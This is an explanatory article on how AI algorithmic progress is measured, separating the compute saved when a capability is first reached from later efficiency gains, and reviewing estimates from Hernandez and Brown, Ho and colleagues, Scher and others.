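# Capability gains and efficiency gains in AI algorithmic progress: how much compute new methods save when a capability is first reached

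## What is the difference between a capability gain and an efficiency gain?

Algorithmic progress in AI means better methods for turning computation into capable systems, such as new network architectures, better training procedures, and better ways of dividing a budget between model size and the amount of training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI capabilities and risks, lists it with computing power and data as one of three drivers of progress. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation developers need each year to repeat something that AI systems can already do.

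That measurement can only begin once some system has succeeded, so it leaves out the compute that the first successful method saved over earlier methods. This omitted saving is the capability gain, and the later saving, as others reach the same level with less compute, is the efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown (2020) suggested in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the capability gain is probably the larger of the two.

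### Compute, thresholds and curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models, which learn by predicting text, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the common approximation of six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

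The count covers the training of the finished model. It excludes failed experiments and inference, the computation used to run the model afterwards. It also excludes prices, because better chips lower the price of an operation every year, which makes training cheaper even when the method doesn't change.

A capability threshold is a fixed level of performance used to compare methods. Hernandez and Brown used the level of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. For language models, the threshold is often a value of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (lower is better). It makes sense to fix performance and compare compute because the ratio of two FLOP counts is meaningful, while points of accuracy are not equal units. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is much harder than raising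 it from 89% to 94%.

A loss threshold is only a proxy for what people usually mean by a capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "performance" for a hard metric such as loss and "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while a capability such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly.

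If a developer trains the same kind of model at several budgets and plots performance against compute, the points usually lie close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such points. A common form for language models is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, *E* a floor that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *α* are constants that depend on the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this form to small Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and found *α* ≈ 0.093 with the floor set at 1.9.

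### One shift, two readings

If a new method does with compute *C* what the old one did with *kC*, its curve is *L* = *E* + *A*(*kC*)^−*α*, which is the old curve moved to the left by a factor of *k*. The new method needs only 1/*k* of the compute to reach the same loss, and it reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call the compute saving the access effect, because more developers can afford the old level of performance, and the lower loss the performance effect, because developers who keep spending as before get a better model.

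The same shift can look very different in size under the two readings. If *k* = 10, the new method uses 90% less compute at equal loss. At equal compute, with the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 19%, since 10^−0.093 is roughly 0.81. Anyone who compares "tenfold" in one study with "19%" in another has to know whether each study held loss or compute fixed.

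Most of the literature reads it sideways, as compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the measure the name compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, and a recipe:

1. Train a model with compute *C* by the old method and note its performance.
2. Train one with the same *C* and the improvement, and note the new performance.
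3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old method would need to match the new performance.
4. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the CEG is 5. The number depends on which old method is used as the reference algorithm.

The gain also depends on the task. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI further trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain can also depend on the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write it as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. An innovation is scale-dependent if *f* varies with *C*, in which case *f* usually increases as *C* does.

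Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to the reference. A developer who uses 10^22 FLOP with a method five times as efficient as the reference has 5 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown explain the idea by imagining that somebody "scales up" the older models to match the newer ones with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

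In practice, the efficiency factor includes much that is not an algorithm in the narrow sense. An essay in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter in which writers at the research institute Epoch AI give their own views, uses the broader term "software progress", which covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Some of this progress happens in post-training, the training that follows initial training on a large body of text, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

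### Splitting the saving at one threshold

Fix a threshold and consider three amounts of compute. *C*_old is what an older method would have needed to reach it, *C*_first is what the first successful system used, and *C*_best is the lowest figure that anyone has achieved since. Then

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{best}}} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{first}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{first}}}{C_{\text{best}}}$$

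or, in words, the total gain is the capability gain times the efficiency gain.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An older method would need 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score on a mathematics test, but nobody tries it. A team with a new method reaches that score using 10^21 FLOP. Four years later, the system that matches the score with the least compute uses 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Quantity (invented numbers) | Calculation | Factor |
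|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 10^24 / 10^21 | 1,000 |
| Efficiency gain | 10^21 / (2.5 × 10^19) | 40 |
| Total gain | 10^24 / (2.5 × 10^19) | 40,000 |

A researcher who collected every system that ever reached the score, with its date and training compute, would have a list that starts at 10^21 and ends at 2.5 × 10^19. From this list, the researcher would correctly calculate a 40-fold improvement, or about 2.5-fold a year. The other factor of 1,000 is missing because the training run that would show it never took place. On a logarithmic scale, the list contains 1.6 of the 4.6 orders of magnitude.

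*C*_old is counterfactual, the compute the older method would have needed to reach the threshold. Once a method exists that does the job with 10^21 FLOP, nobody has a reason to use a thousand times as much compute on its predecessor. Before that, perhaps nobody could have paid for such a run or had much confidence that it would work. The usual substitute is to train the older method at affordable sizes, fit a scaling law and extrapolate. If the affordable runs in the example stop at 10^20 FLOP, the curve has to hold for another four orders of magnitude. It may also flatten out below the threshold, in which case no finite amount of compute would be enough and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

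The efficiency gain is more certain because it compares two training runs that actually happened. It can still be hard to measure, since companies often don't disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. The system known to have used the least compute also may not be the most efficient one possible. Published figures can correct these errors, but the only way to find out what the older method would have done at 10^24 FLOP is to run it at that scale.

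*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that if anyone had scaled up the old models, later researchers would be measuring ordinary catch-up instead. In the invented example, if a laboratory had used 10^24 FLOP on the old method a year before the new one appeared, its system would have been the first to succeed. The capability gain over the old method would then be 1, the efficiency gain would be 40,000, and the total would be unchanged. Since the algorithms are the same in both cases, the line between the two gains depends partly on who used how much compute and when. A large capability gain therefore does not by itself show that the new method was a different kind of invention from the refinements that followed.

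A capability gain also has to be stated relative to a specific earlier method. It might be 1,000-fold compared with the best method of the year before, and a million-fold compared with one from a decade earlier. An efficiency gain is always measured from the first successful run.

Other authors use these two terms differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "capability" to mean the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can perform, and "efficiency" to mean the research output they deliver per unit of compute on those tasks. Neither is a ratio of training budgets at a threshold, and the paper's figures can't be converted into the ones above.

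### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The MIRI post separates two rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to train a system with a given capability falls once some system has reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the highest capability attainable, given an assumed path of compute. These correspond only roughly to the efficiency gain and the capability gain, respectively.

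Catch-up progress is the efficiency gain expressed per year, but a published catch-up rate is seldom just the first compute figure divided by the latest. The usual method fits a line through the systems that each set a new low for compute at a given threshold, repeats this at other thresholds and averages the slopes. The result depends on the averaging and on where each line starts. One of the thresholds in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a score of 45 on an index of ten benchmarks. The line there starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark with, by outside estimates, about an order of magnitude less compute. The gap was that large because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its score, not because algorithms improved that much in a week.

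Frontier progress corresponds less closely to a capability gain. A capability gain is measured at one threshold against one reference algorithm, and it may have built up over any length of time. Frontier progress is a rate, and it includes every improvement that carries over to the largest training runs, even those that count as efficiency gains at lower thresholds. In the invented example, a developer who still has 10^21 FLOP four years later, and a method 40 times as efficient as the first successful one, has 4 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute relative to that first method. That may be enough to cross a higher threshold that no system has reached. The same 40-fold improvement is then an efficiency gain at the old threshold and part of the capability gain at the new one.

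Some savings in reproducing an existing capability do not carry over to reaching a new one. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability, but the stronger model must already exist. Developers who follow also know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. Both effects help them catch up but do little for the leader. However, a better algorithm may save more compute at the frontier. If returns to extra compute diminish rapidly there, matching the algorithm's improvement with compute alone would take an enormous amount of it. It is unclear how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks, as opposed to loss.

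*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives an idea of how far the two can diverge. Over its sample period, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5, and most of the advance at the frontier came from a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. The 8,000-fold figure is the extreme case and includes know-how specific to individual developers and models, so it isn't directly comparable to the 7.5. Even so, the fall in compute at modest levels is a very poor measure of how fast algorithms improve at the frontier.

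Frontier progress is hard to measure for the same reason as a capability gain, because measuring it depends on the results of training runs that nobody carried out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate to the way economists measure productivity growth. Researchers take the rise in capability, subtract what a scaling law attributes to extra training compute, and credit the remainder to algorithms. The subtraction depends on what the older algorithms would have achieved with the newer compute budgets.

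## Why did the authors of the 2020 study think they had missed the larger part?

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown wrote *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* while working at OpenAI. They wanted a measure of algorithmic progress that policymakers and industry leaders could follow. They found a larger efficiency gain than most researchers who heard of it had expected. But Hernandez and Brown argued that this figure might greatly understate progress because it left out the capability gain.

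### Training to AlexNet's level

AlexNet, which labels photographs from a large public collection called ImageNet, set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained nearly all of them on the same 1.28 million images with open-source code, and noted when each one first did as well as AlexNet. (EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for their own network.) The compute is then proportional to a simple product:

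$$\text{epochs} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{FLOP per image}$$

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. EfficientNet needed about 22 times fewer epochs, each with half the operations, so it used 44 times less compute. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months over those seven years. Moore's law, the trend in which chip density doubles every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

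Each network in this table used less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy than any before it:

| Network | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

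The total efficiency gain rose steadily, but its two components, fewer epochs and less compute per epoch, did not. GoogLeNet needed 8 epochs, but each used 2.6 times as much compute as an AlexNet epoch. ShuffleNet needed 24 epochs, each using less than a fifth as much compute as an AlexNet epoch.

Hernandez and Brown credited the gains to a handful of techniques, including sparser connections, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network during training) and automated searches for better architectures. They ran few experiments to separate these contributions. In one, they shrank ResNet-50, a 2015 network built for higher accuracy, to a size better suited to AlexNet's level. This ordinary change alone cut the compute by a factor of 2.1.

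The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 epochs, but it had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 and finished at 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown note in a footnote that they would have reported a 30-fold gain if the original run had stopped at epoch 62. The training schedule they used for the newer networks also affected the result. With the standard schedule, which cuts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold every 30 epochs, many networks passed AlexNet's mark at exactly epoch 31. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

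Other choices probably lowered the estimate. AlexNet was the only network heavily tuned for its level of accuracy, and the authors believed that the version they trained started from better initial settings than the original. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later added that the result depends on the benchmark and threshold, and that an easy threshold makes algorithmic gains look smaller because early models can reach it with a little more compute. By 2023 Hernandez himself thought that 16 months was too slow. He said in *How quickly is AI advancing?*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, that more recent work pointed to a doubling time of perhaps nine to twelve months. All of these corrections apply to the efficiency gain after AlexNet.

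The measure can miss an advance, as VGG-11 shows. This 2014 network needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it counts as a step backwards at that threshold. But its final accuracy was about 87%, which the AlexNet run never reached. To know whether VGG-11 was the more efficient method at 87%, Hernandez and Brown would have needed to know what a larger AlexNet could do.

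### Translation, Go and Dota

Image classification might have been an unusual case, so the authors looked for other tasks with enough public information to make the same calculation, and found three.

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Compute saving | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
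| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

They also checked a harder threshold on ImageNet, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50. There they found a tenfold saving in four years, or a doubling every 17 months, which is close to the rate at AlexNet's level. The compute figures that OpenAI lists in its post about the paper, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, would make the saving about 23-fold, although the post also gives it as 10. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day.)

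The largest figure in the table, 61, compares the Transformer with a baseline that used a lot of compute. Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the Transformer matched its score a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. But the Seq2Seq figure covers an ensemble, several networks whose outputs the developers combined. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier OpenAI analysis, puts a single Seq2Seq run at 7 or 8 × 10^18 FLOP. Against that, the saving would be 11- or 12-fold, though a single network would presumably have scored lower. The 61 is a fair ratio at the ensemble's score, but part of it reflects the extra compute the ensemble used to gain the last few points.

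For Go, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The Dota figure compares OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, with a second version that OpenAI trained from scratch to the same skill. The first version had trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, so some of its extra compute went to adapting to those changes. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups, unlike the rates for images and translation, which reflect the work of a large community.

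### What happened before the count began

AlexNet has a total gain of 1 in the first table because the method uses it as the reference, even though no earlier system had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet had saved a significant amount of compute over earlier image classifiers, but they didn't try to estimate the saving because the question was "less tractable". The method therefore certainly leaves something out, but their view that the omission is large is a judgement. They offer no data on image classification that could distinguish a 2-fold saving from a 2,000-fold one.

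Their numerical example comes from games. DQN was an early DeepMind network that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. Hernandez and Brown write that scaling up DQN until it played Go as well as AlphaGo "could easily" have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more.

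This is an informed guess about an experiment that nobody ran. They fitted no curve to DQN's performance at Go, and they lacked the information to include the AlphaGo that beat Lee in their table, so neither side of the ratio has measured compute. Any estimate would also have to extrapolate a very long way. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, used roughly 60 million times as much training compute as DQN did on Atari. The guess is plausible because a DQN can't look ahead, which matters a great deal in Go, but the true factor could be much larger or smaller than 1,000.

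The most general argument goes back to when the only available method for a problem was brute-force search, which means trying every possibility. Hernandez and Brown point out that algorithmic progress moves a problem from brute force into lower complexity classes, where the compute needed grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. Sorting, an example they use elsewhere in the paper, shows how quickly the savings grow. A simple method takes about *n*² steps to sort *n* items, and quicksort takes about *n* log *n* on average, so the saving is about 50,000-fold for a million items and more than 30 million-fold for a billion. Brute force usually scales far worse than *n*², so the factor for a problem like Go would be astronomical.

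This argument has the firmest support, because the compute that brute force needs can be calculated without an experiment. It is also the least informative about AlexNet or AlphaGo. Exhaustive search was not a realistic way to classify photographs in 2011, and the saving relative to it includes everything that computer scientists had discovered up to then. The saving relative to the previous year's best method might be tiny. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that such comparisons sometimes yield "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". They still took the argument as some support for the idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards. That idea is about speed, so testing it requires dates as well as the total saving.

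None of these arguments rests on a measured capability gain. The closest the paper comes is a measurement from outside AI. Robert Bixby, chief executive of the optimization software company Gurobi, tested successive commercial programs on 1,892 optimization problems with the hardware held fixed. The programs doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. If a program hadn't found the best solution after 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), Bixby recorded that as its time. Older programs probably hit this limit more often, on problems where they might have needed days or centuries. Hernandez and Brown therefore regard the measured speed-up as conservative, although they add that Bixby had a commercial interest in showing fast progress.

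Bixby's benchmark at least shows that researchers make an old method look better than it was if they leave out or cap the compute it would have needed for problems it couldn't solve. The size of this bias depends on the missing numbers.

The authors' wording varies with the claim. In a section heading, they write that new capabilities are "probably" a larger portion of progress than observed efficiency gains, while in the text under it they write that 44-fold "may strongly underestimate" progress on image classification. In its post, OpenAI writes that a breakthrough may bring the resources needed for a capability down from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and gives new capabilities the larger share of "overall conceptual progress". Conceptual progress has no unit, so someone could agree that inventing AlexNet took more insight than refining it and still think that AlexNet reduced the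 compute needed by less than 44-fold compared with the best earlier classifier.

Hernandez was more specific in an interview published as *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said that unlocking a new capability might cut the compute it needs by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and that "a lot of the gains in a domain" come at that moment. He didn't give a calculation for either number. In the paper, the section that makes this argument gives only one figure, the 1,000 for Go, and a later section refers back to it as showing that new capabilities "might represent 100x or more". The 100 looks like a cautious rounding down of the Go figure.

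### From 25-fold to 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown used the argument to interpret an estimate of effective compute. OpenAI had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, with each run's figure meant to be right within a factor of two or three. For the efficiency of the algorithms they took 25, the gain from ShuffleNet v2, because the period ended in 2018 and EfficientNet came a year later. The product is their estimate of the growth in effective compute:

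$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5 \text{ million}$$

On this estimate, the largest experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective compute of those in 2012. The authors call this the more speculative part of their work, with good reason, since the factor of 25 comes from image classifiers, while the largest runs by 2018 were training systems for games and language. They argue that 25 is still more likely to be too low than too high for such systems, because the gains in translation were larger, the short-term rates in Go and Dota were faster, and the estimate did not count new capabilities.

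If a capability gain of the size they had in mind belongs in the calculation, the algorithms' share of the total rises considerably. The first row below is their published estimate, and the other two multiply it by the factors Hernandez mentioned in the interview. The last column gives the algorithms' share on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally.

| Assumed capability gain | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Algorithms' share |
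|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 7.5 million | 20% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 750 million | 38% |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 7.5 billion | 45% |

In an interview, Arden Koehler asked Hernandez how he could call the effects of compute and algorithms close in magnitude when the first was 300,000-fold and the second 25-fold. Hernandez replied that the 25 was a lower bound, which might be too low by a factor of 100 or 1,000 "some of the time". His case for treating algorithms as a comparable driver of progress therefore depended on gains he hadn't measured. He also made a weaker argument from the measured gain alone. Because the two factors multiply, doubling either helps as much as doubling the other, and a 25-fold gain is already too large to ignore.

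It is also unclear how much of the missing gain belongs to the period from 2012 to 2018. The study lists AlexNet, Seq2Seq and the original AlphaGo among the contributions that its 25-fold estimate leaves out. But the estimate compares 2018 with scaled-up models of 2012, and AlexNet was one of those models. Whatever compute it saved over its predecessors is already in the starting point, and adding it again would count progress from before the period began. The case for a missing gain is stronger for Seq2Seq and AlphaGo, which appeared in 2014 and 2016. Measuring it would require comparing each system's first success with a scaled-up method from 2012, and no one has a compute figure for the older method.

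### The remedy they proposed

Hernandez and Brown suggested filling the gap by fitting scaling laws to the older methods and extrapolating. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI had just found that such laws held for language models over several orders of magnitude of compute. Hernandez and Brown did not do this for AlexNet's predecessors or for DQN, and later researchers have tried it mainly on language models.

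They also recommended looking at the whole curve when the ratio is absurdly large. A ratio of 10^30 might mean that the old method improves very slowly, or that it stopped improving just short of the threshold. The curves show which of these happened, and whether the new method is better at every level of performance or only at the top. GoogLeNet, for example, did better than AlexNet at every amount of compute that Hernandez and Brown plotted.

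Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that some past systems "just smoothly scale up", while others "fall off a cliff" and could not reach a certain level of capability even with astronomical amounts of compute. A curve fitted to small training runs may not show that a system will fail this way. Scaling laws are therefore most reliable for old methods that were still improving steadily, but the capability gain should be largest where the old methods would have failed.

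## How fast does the compute needed for an existing capability fall?

Efficiency gains compare training runs that actually took place, but the yearly rates published since 2020 still range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Individual trend lines within those studies imply rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Much of the spread comes from how researchers draw the trend.

### Two ways to measure the rate

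The direct method takes the systems that each reached a given performance threshold with less compute than any earlier system, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the rate of decline. If compute halves every *H* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*H*) a year. The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found on ImageNet is therefore a 1.7-fold yearly fall, and a halving time of 8 months would be 2.8-fold.

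This method requires very little theory, but it needs several systems at about the same level of capability, with reliable compute figures for each. Few benchmarks stay informative for more than a year or two, and many companies keep their compute figures secret. Most published trend lines therefore have fewer than ten data points.

The other method uses every system, whatever its level, and fits one formula that relates performance to compute and date. In its simplest form,

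$$\text{performance} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + g \times \text{years} + \text{constant}$$

One year of progress then has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(*g*/*k*). Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a year of better methods adds 5 points at unchanged compute. The year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

The formula can draw on hundreds of systems instead of a handful, but developers have mostly introduced better methods and larger compute budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Misjudging this can change the estimate a lot because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. If tenfold more compute adds only 5 points in the example, the same year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 instead of 3.2.

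### Images and text up to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the statistical method to about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is about a 2.5-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

They also calculated the halving time separately for different levels of accuracy, measured here as the share of images for which a classifier's single best guess is right. AlexNet scores about 63% on this stricter measure. The last column shows their figures converted to yearly rates.

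| Accuracy threshold | Halving time in months | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

The jump in the last row probably comes from a ceiling in the fitted formula. The formula calculates accuracy as the product of a compute term and a data term, neither of which can exceed 1. For AlexNet's 1.28 million training images and the methods of 2012, the data term is about 0.86, so no amount of compute would have taken a 2012 classifier to 88% on those images. Just below such a ceiling, a slightly better method saves an enormous amount of compute. The rate at 88% therefore depends heavily on how much compute older methods would have needed for an accuracy they never reached, so this efficiency figure includes some of the capability gain.

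For language models, the figure that most later discussions start from is a threefold fall each year, from Ho and colleagues in 2024. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They took a standard scaling law for parameters *N* and training tokens *D* and let each passing year act like an increase in both:

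$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(*a*+*b*) each year. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6.

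If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the saving would be about 22,000-fold. A halving time of 14.3 months would give only 190-fold, while 4.5 months would give 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The saving may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues put it at perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in a decade.

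*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares the rate of about 3x with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4x a year, and Gundlach and co-workers estimated 3x from falling prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. These figures support the rate less strongly than their closeness suggests, since one is an executive's guess and the other is based on prices.

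### Do better laboratories also train larger models?

Parker Whitfill disputed Ho and colleagues' assumption that everyone had equally good methods at any given date. The fit separates the effect of size from the effect of time by comparing large and small models from the same period. If the developers of the larger models also had better algorithms, the fit attributes some of the gains from those algorithms to size. The fitted return to size, *β*, is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, which is the yearly improvement divided by *β*, is too low. If developers with small budgets had the better algorithms, perhaps because they had to economise, *β* is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

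Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds the first case plausible because firms with strong data engineering tend to have both large datasets and good algorithms. In simulations, the bias could make progress look up to four times too fast or too slow. However, a rough check points to the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed avoid this bias, and they give a much larger *β* than the roughly 0.04 from the language-model data. From that comparison, Whitfill estimates that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine.

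Dividing the growth rate by nine stretches the halving time from 8 months to 6 years. A yearly gain of 3x would shrink to about 1.13x, slower than Moore's law. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 study, has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The factor of nine is probably too pessimistic. Most of the formulas that Ho and colleagues fitted have no floor *E*, and an exponent for the whole loss is always smaller than an exponent for the part above the floor. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the yearly improvement in the same proportion, so the rate hardly changes. If the experimental values come from curves with a floor, part of the ninefold gap is a difference in units. Whitfill's general point still holds, because nobody knows how algorithm quality and budget were correlated in the years before 2023, and the answer could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

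### Estimates for 2023 to 2025

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies the direct method to recent models. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, and drew a line at every fifth point of the index. The median slope of the twelve lines is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Taking other evidence into account, he expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

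The same month, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage of long-lived benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty on this scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty scores about 50%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link those tests.

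Converting capability gains into compute savings requires *k*, which measures how much capability rises with extra compute when everything else stays the same. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same algorithms and data. On average, *k* was 0.168. Capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 units a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

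That result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold rate, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold because its larger models gained less from their extra compute. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why that family differs. When they instead estimated *k* from all models with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This estimate is biased downwards, since the larger models were often also newer and part of their advantage came from better methods. A plain regression on compute and date gave 20-fold, and lines fitted through record-setting models gave a median of 10-fold.

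In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho weighed these studies and guessed that the compute needed for an existing capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. His figure includes post-training, for which there is too little public data to fit a trend. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but doubts that several methods would point to rapid progress by coincidence. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Based on how earlier GPT models scaled with compute, the difference implies an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

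| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Statistical fit to text-prediction scores | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%, with updated data) |
| Scher (2025), median | 2023–2025 | Twelve lines through record-setters | 16x | 2x–30,000x across thresholds |
| Scher (2025), weighted mean | 2023–2025 | The same, with chosen weights | 57x | The same |
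| Scher (2025), personal view | Following year | Judgement | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Mostly 2023–2025 | Statistical fit to 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x across Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | Mostly 2023–2025 | Compute and date together | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct | Mostly 2023–2025 | Lines through record-setters | 10x | 2x–400x across levels |
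| Anson Ho (2026) | Recent models | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

These rows are not independent, because they share much of Epoch AI's compute data and Anson Ho led or wrote five of the eight. The ranges also measure different things. A range across thresholds shows how much individual lines differ, but gives little information about the uncertainty of their median.

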